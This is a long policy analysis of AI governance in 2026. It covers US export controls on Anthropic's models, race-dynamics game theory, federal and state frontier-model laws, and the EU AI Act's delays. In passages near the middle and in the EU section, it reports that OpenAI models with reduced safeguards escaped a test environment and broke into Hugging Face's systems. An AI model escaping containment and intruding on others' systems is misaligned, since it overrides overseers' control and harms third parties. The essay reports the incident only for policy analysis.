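Many people suspected another motive because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department designated the company a *supply-chain risk*. This label keeps a supplier out of defence work, and officials normally reserve it for companies an adversary might use for sabotage.

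Both sides have a defensible principle. The department argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a product, and that a private supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic argues that a company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. Neither principle makes the company a security threat, since the department could have bought from someone else.

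In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. Anthropic was still contesting the designation when the June order arrived. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious and considers the export order's legal basis more plausible.

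Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that his department had been right to drop Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the earlier designation led people to ask whether the government was singling the company out.

### Safety rule, security control or leverage

As with a chip licence, one can judge the order's purpose by what would have turned a refusal into an approval. If the order was a safety rule, a better safeguard should have been enough, and that is roughly what happened. Fable came back with a new classifier. Lutnick approved and promoted the model in the same sentence, saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable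 5 and Mythos 5*.

A safety rule should also apply to other models that pose the same danger, and to domestic users. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Americans can misuse Fable too, but the letter left them free to use it.

The order fits a security control better on paper. When Lutnick withdrew it, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A worldwide limit also makes some sense, because a Chinese intelligence agency could rent access through a company in Canada. But the agency could also use an American front company or a stolen account, and checking nationality is a poor way to detect either.

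The outcome gives little support to the understandable suspicion that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. None of the published commitments permits the military uses that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to limit a release. There is better evidence that officials gained leverage over developers in general. They had a specific worry about a safeguard, used a security power to force a quick answer, and ended up with more influence over later releases than any published rule gave them.

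### A letter compared with a rule

BIS has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security notes that the letters often precede public rules. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign buyer of a mass-market product, and no general rule on access to models had followed by the time BIS deleted the weights control in November.

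| | January 2025 weights control | June 2026 letter | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Exporters of qualifying closed models | Anthropic | Suppliers of the listed chips |
| Published criteria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time to comply | Four months | About 90 minutes | Three days after filing |
| Public comments | Invited after publication | None | Invited for 60 days after publication |

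Even the two rules in the table moved faster than ordinary rulemaking. Kessler confirmed that the June letter did not go through the interagency review that an ordinary licence application gets, and said it didn't need to. A bipartisan group of four House members asked whether Commerce had skipped steps that the 2018 Act requires before controlling an emerging technology. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked what standard separated Fable from other models and what Anthropic had to do to have the order lifted.

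Commerce can reasonably argue that it needs speed and secrecy in an emergency, since a month of public comment on a working jailbreak would help attackers. But that doesn't explain why it could not publish criteria afterwards, or consult other departments during the 18 days. Other developers still have to guess which capability would prompt a letter. Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which BIS identifies the technical features that concern it and lists them in an existing temporary category for emerging technologies.

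### What allies learned

Foreign governments and companies had treated access to American models as an ordinary commercial service. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that it is now a privilege the United States can revoke within days, even from allies. Frontier models are becoming useful for defending hospitals, banks and power grids, so losing them could weaken a country's defences, while attackers may keep similar tools by running open models or renting closed ones under false pretences. The United States can also restore access selectively, as it did on June 26, and could attach conditions such as limits on Chinese technology. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

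Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, compare this with satellite navigation. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived its system and China built another, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

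A national AI model would be harder to sustain than a navigation satellite, which works for years, because a leading model may fall behind in months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a country that spent $1 billion on a run in 2027 would need to spend about $5.8 billion on one in 2029 to keep up. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs up to 180 megawatts of power.

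Building data centres at home doesn't remove the dependence either. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in a CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that avoids American cloud companies may still rely on American chips, which also need licences in many places.

As a cheaper fallback, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments run open models on computers they control for their most sensitive work, which would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They also recommend negotiating guaranteed access to the best closed models and sharing computing with neighbouring countries. Older capabilities get cheaper quickly, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

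Open Chinese models are a useful but weaker fallback for customers who lose access to American models. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a simulated company network it completed 17 of 32 attack steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It never achieved the most serious result on any of 41 tasks that involved exploiting browser software, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

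Open models carry political risks too. China could stop its companies from releasing them, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights. They also admit that the danger is mostly in the future. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a hospital can fix without a frontier model.

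### Lost trust and the security gain

The damage to American exports is plausible but hard to measure. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* reports that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries will turn to Chinese AI if Washington can withhold access at will. Neither paper supports its claim with sales figures, and most large customers could not have changed suppliers in the 18 days before the order was lifted. But the order showed them that they might need another supplier, and the government still has the power to issue another one like it. That works against the government's effort to spread American AI technology abroad.

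The security gain looks small if Anthropic's tests were right, because someone who lost access to Fable could have produced the same exploit with weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which Commerce cannot switch off. If Sacks was right, the order kept a serious weapon from foreign attackers until Anthropic fixed the safeguard, and that may have been worth a few weeks of lost business. CAISI's test results would help settle this. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which, if accurate, makes the emergency order harder to justify.

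The policy behind the order may have been sound, even if the order itself was doubtful. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had recommended controlling access to running models as one of several layers, because people will find a way round any single control. A published standard with exemptions for allies could have controlled access with less damage to trust.

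Limits on foreign customers would not cover every danger from these models. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No customer was involved, so a licence requirement for foreign users would not have prevented this. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the incident.

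## The argument that safety rules cost a country its lead

Preventing an accident inside a developer's own laboratory takes rules on how companies build, test and release models, because limits on foreign customers cannot do it. The usual objection to such rules in Washington is that they would help China. On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" the country's lead (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a weaker order 12 days later.

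The argument behind this objection is:

1. Safety rules slow down the developers who have to follow them.
2. Rival countries will not accept equal rules.
3. Being ahead in AI matters greatly for a country's security and prosperity.
4. Safety rules should therefore be light.

A country can regulate without giving up much if the rules barely delay developers, if China adopts similar ones, or if a lead of a few months makes little difference. The argument also lacks a necessary comparison between the danger of falling behind and the danger of an accident.

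### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects safety. They assume that:

- Several teams (n of them) compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins.
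- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking, because skimping on safety can add at most one point to a team's score.

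The teams settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in n anyway, so it also adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

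s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and with e and μ both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more risk to stay ahead when its lead over the second team is smaller. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give in four cases.

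| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, a larger field is less likely to have a weak, reckless winner. Less enmity always reduces the danger. Knowing more about capabilities increases it compared with knowing nothing, which is a difficulty for laws that require developers to publish what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

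The paper does not work out what happens when only one side regulates, but its assumptions can be used to do so. Take two teams with e and μ equal to 1, and suppose a law holds one of them to complete safety. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the unregulated team does best by raising its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it needs less risk to beat a slower rival. It wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 12 percent. The regulated team wins less often, but its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25 percent to 33 percent because its victories never end in disaster.

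The regulated team does much worse if each team knows its own and its rival's capability. The rival can then always take just enough risk to win. The chance of disaster falls from 67 percent to 17 percent, but the regulated team never wins. The race argument is therefore strongest when rivals can judge each other's progress accurately and a country considers a rival's success about as bad as a disaster. Real safety laws demand far less than complete safety, so their effects in either direction would be smaller.

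### What the model leaves out

In the model, the race has a single finish line, and a disaster ends the race for everyone. A smaller accident can instead set back the company that causes it. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding.

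Customers also reward some kinds of safety. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed adding a government regulator to the paper's model and argued that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. A bank, for example, will pay more for an AI system that does not leak its clients' records, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop strangers from using the same system to make a weapon. The case for regulation is strongest for this second kind of safety, because markets provide less of it.

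### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

American policy offers a partial test of the race argument, because the federal government first put obligations on developers, then removed them, and later returned to testing. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for mobilising industry, to impose reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to pass any test before releasing a model.

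Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In its AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, the administration told agencies to remove rules that held back AI and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome ones. But it also called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, and asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. So even officials who described AI policy as a race supported some safety work. But CAISI had no power to demand a model, so it could test only what developers agreed to share.

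### Testing before release in 2026

The order that Trump declined to sign in May would reportedly have given the government access to models 90 days before release, according to TechTarget. The lobbying firm BGR says he rejected it hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

The June 2 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, created a voluntary system. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

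This was still a marked change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting requirements (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. Officials still wanted to lead in AI, but they now had a security reason to examine models before release.

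The system may be less voluntary than it appears. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a voluntary framework with mandatory implications, and TechTarget suggests that government contractors may be unofficially required to take part. Commerce also restricted Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed the order.

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the tests' metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials have a good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That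 reason applies much less to the procedure and timetable. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews delay releases, as the race argument predicts they will. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to trust institutions about AI's results without verifiable evidence.

The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the framework. It gave Commerce's standards institute, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties to the White House could give the testers more influence, but could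 also make it harder for them to report a danger that might delay an American company's release.

### State laws on frontier models

States adopted some of the AI safety rules that the federal government had not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers later amended, that December. The two laws are very similar.

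| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; publish a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; publish a report on each new model |
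| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which goes further by requiring independent audits, according to *A view from DC*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

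### Attempts to override the states

*Pre-emption* is the power of federal law to override state law. Congress has not used it for AI safety. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried something similar by executive order. On December 11, 2025, he told the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right that an executive order does not repeal a statute. The task force can ask courts to strike down a state law, but it has to show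 that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

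Colorado replaced its AI Act on May 14, 2026, while it faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies on notices to consumers, removed important safety and testing requirements. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill on frontier models died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still went on to defeat a sitting state senator.

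Congress has considered adding federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state ones. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would have restricted state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the draft's pre-emption clause drew substantial criticism.

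On July 23 they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size:

- All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to Commerce.
- Those with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit.
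- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously.

Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. An order would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could challenge it in court. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received Commerce's letter in June.

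The outside assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could make the race argument within this safety test by counting the country's technological lead as a benefit.

In return, the original bill barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It targeted the California, New York and Illinois measures in particular. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version with *floor pre-emption*, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force.

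Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to two committees in July. So as of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to test frontier models before release or overrides state AI safety laws. California's law is in force, and New York's will take effect in January. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress that month, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state rules to keep differing even if a federal standard becomes more likely.

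### Whether the rules slow developers

Economic theory does not settle whether safety rules slow innovation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Poorly designed rules can suppress innovation, protect established companies and push work to less regulated places, while well-designed rules can stimulate innovation, for example by setting common standards that enlarge a market.

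A company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have spent $10 billion on development in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If it spent $25 million a year on compliance, enough for 50 staff at $500,000 each, that would be 0.75 percent of its development budget. The same amount would be 7.5 percent of the budget of a company that had spent $1 billion in three years. The heavier burden on smaller developers supports giving them fewer duties, but it does not support the claim that these laws would stop the largest American companies from leading.

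Several leading developers also published plans for managing catastrophic risks before any law required them to. SB 53 therefore probably adds little to those companies' costs, though it also improves public safety less than it would if they had been doing nothing. Its main benefit is that it makes it harder for a company to drop its promises when a competitor gets ahead. But the maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.03 percent of a $3.3 billion budget, so a company determined to win could treat it as a minor expense.

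Delaying releases may reduce a country's lead more than assigning staff to compliance does. If testing delayed every American release by 30 days, the average seven-month lead over China that Epoch AI estimated would shrink to about six months. It would not shrink by another month with each new model unless testing also delayed training of the next one. A 90-day delay would cut the lead to about four months, so the change from the May draft to the June order could matter. The government can also test a model while its developer prepares to sell it, in which case the delay may be close to zero.

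After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the American lead narrowed for a time but did not collapse. New chip restrictions and other changes also affected the lead, so this is weak evidence that the law did no harm.

### The argument about fifty sets of rules

Industry groups say the main cost comes from having many different state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the campaign by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The group's chief economist estimated that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion of extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws as a whole, so it is of little use for judging what safety rules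 cost the few companies that train frontier models.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but 131 became law, so the number of bills exaggerates the burden. Those laws cover many subjects, and only a few govern catastrophic risks from frontier models.

A company can comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act by using one risk plan and meeting whichever deadline is shorter in each situation. Differences between state laws would be a more serious problem if one state required something that another prohibited, or if dozens of regulators interpreted similar words differently. CCIA made this argument against Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill.

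A stronger objection to state laws than their number is that one state can in effect set policy for the rest. A developer usually sells one model nationwide, so it has to meet the rules of the strictest large state, whose legislators voters elsewhere never chose. A single federal law would avoid that. But if it pre-empted state laws without imposing duties of its own, nothing would replace them, and if it set only a minimum standard (floor pre-emption), the differences between states that industry dislikes would remain. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the act as a way to get both a uniform standard and oversight "without undermining American innovation". Trahan's revision gives up much of the uniformity.

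### Whether rivals will accept equal rules

China and the United States have made limited commitments about AI before. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

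Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

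These talks weaken the claim that China will refuse any common limit, but they do not show that it will accept rules equal to American ones. Neither government has published a test that both countries' developers must pass, or a way to check that they passed. A channel for reporting incidents could be useful even without a treaty on common rules, because a warning about a model that escapes its developer's control helps both countries.

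China also regulates its own AI companies for its own reasons, and some of its rules are stricter than American federal law. The effect of regulation on the race depends on the total burden on each country's developers, which can be similar even when the rules differ. Some rules are also worthwhile whatever China does. For example, a rule that helps prevent people from using American models to attack American hospitals protects patients even if Chinese developers face no equivalent rule.

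### How much a lead is worth

A short lead could be very valuable if the first country to develop a much more powerful AI can use it to speed up research and move further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assume something close to this, because their race has one winner. A lead is worth less if competitors can soon copy the leader's methods, or if a country's strength depends more on how widely its companies and armed forces use AI than on who has the best model. Market evidence so far better supports the second view, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, but a future model could change that.

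Protecting a country's lead is also a reason for some safety rules. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require the largest developers to explain how they protect their model weights, and a country could lose its lead faster through theft of those weights than through a month of testing.

In the version of the model where everyone knows everyone's capabilities, a larger lead also lets the leader take more safety precautions. On this view, export controls and safety rules can support each other, because a country that slows its rival gains time to test its own models. Officials who cite the race as a reason to oppose even inexpensive tests are protecting a lead without using it to reduce the danger.

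The argument is much stronger against a halt that applies only to American companies. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won and Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, China's best models would match the halted American ones in about seven months.

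## Europe and Britain: safety rules, growth and chipmaking equipment

The European Union's (EU) AI Act sets binding rules for frontier models, which the US Congress has not done. But in July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the act just before they were due to apply. Britain's government promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024 and still has none. The EU and Britain both want AI companies to invest and grow at home, so critics suspect them of giving up protections to attract business.

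### Regulatory competition

*Regulatory competition* is the pressure on governments to loosen their rules because companies and investment can move to places with lighter ones. Governments accept more risk to keep developers from leaving, whereas in the race model the developers themselves take more risk to win.

A government may also loosen a rule because the rule is bad, for instance because companies cannot work out how to comply. Unlike a concession meant to keep companies from leaving, this correction would still make sense if no company could leave the country or withhold its products.

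The AI Act applies to anyone who supplies AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A Paris developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply to sell its model in France. Companies can more credibly threaten to withhold a product or build a data centre elsewhere than to relocate. Meta, for example, kept a new model out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Strict rules can also spread beyond the EU, because a company may find it cheaper to build one set of safeguards for all its customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

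### What the AI Act requires

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.

The EU's AI Act permits *high-risk* systems if their providers manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots, or systems for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring credit.

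The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. As in those states, providers do not need official approval before releasing a model.

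### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start.

| Rules | Original date | Present date | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| General-purpose models: duties | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
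| General-purpose models: Commission's enforcement powers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems for sensitive purposes | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | No |

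The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved AI in machinery to a separate law, and extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Employers must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

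The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties altogether. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 will qualify for this exemption, though it would have had to comply under the original timetable.

### What the EU can enforce now

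The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

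The EU's AI Office has used only its milder powers so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

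Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that its models' break-in at Hugging Face is exempt. The Commission's best answer is that the Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model, not only from selling it.

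### Who wanted the delay, and why

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. France and Germany later backed a one-year delay for high-risk systems. The US government also pressed for lighter rules. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

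More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Omnibus as a retreat from fundamental rights. In November 2026, a group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier models. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

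Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave Brussels more time.

The lack of official EU technical standards was a good reason for a delay, regardless of whether companies would leave. Providers that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the rules. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to supervise the rules. A company could still have tried to comply without standards, but at a higher cost and with less certainty that regulators would accept the result.

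The EU's choice of which rules to delay is also better explained as a correction than as regulatory competition. A government afraid of losing companies would first relax the rules for those most able to withhold their products, which here are the large American model developers. But the EU kept those developers' duties on schedule and gave most of the relief to manufacturers and smaller companies, which are less able to leave.

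The length of the delay is harder to defend on these grounds. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates the fixed start. This gives companies certainty, but they will have until December 2027 to comply even if the standards are ready early that year.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's position

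Europe is far behind in frontier AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

The AI Act cannot have caused most of this gap, because its duties for model developers began only in August 2025. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised EU regulation but also documented other causes. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Funds in the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent in the United States. Barriers between EU countries also divide the home market. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that these barriers have the same effect on services as a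 tariff of about 110 percent.

Britain's experience suggests that the AI Act is not the main obstacle to AI growth in Europe. Britain left the EU before the Act was passed and has no equivalent law, yet private investment in AI there was $4.5 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States. Its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014.

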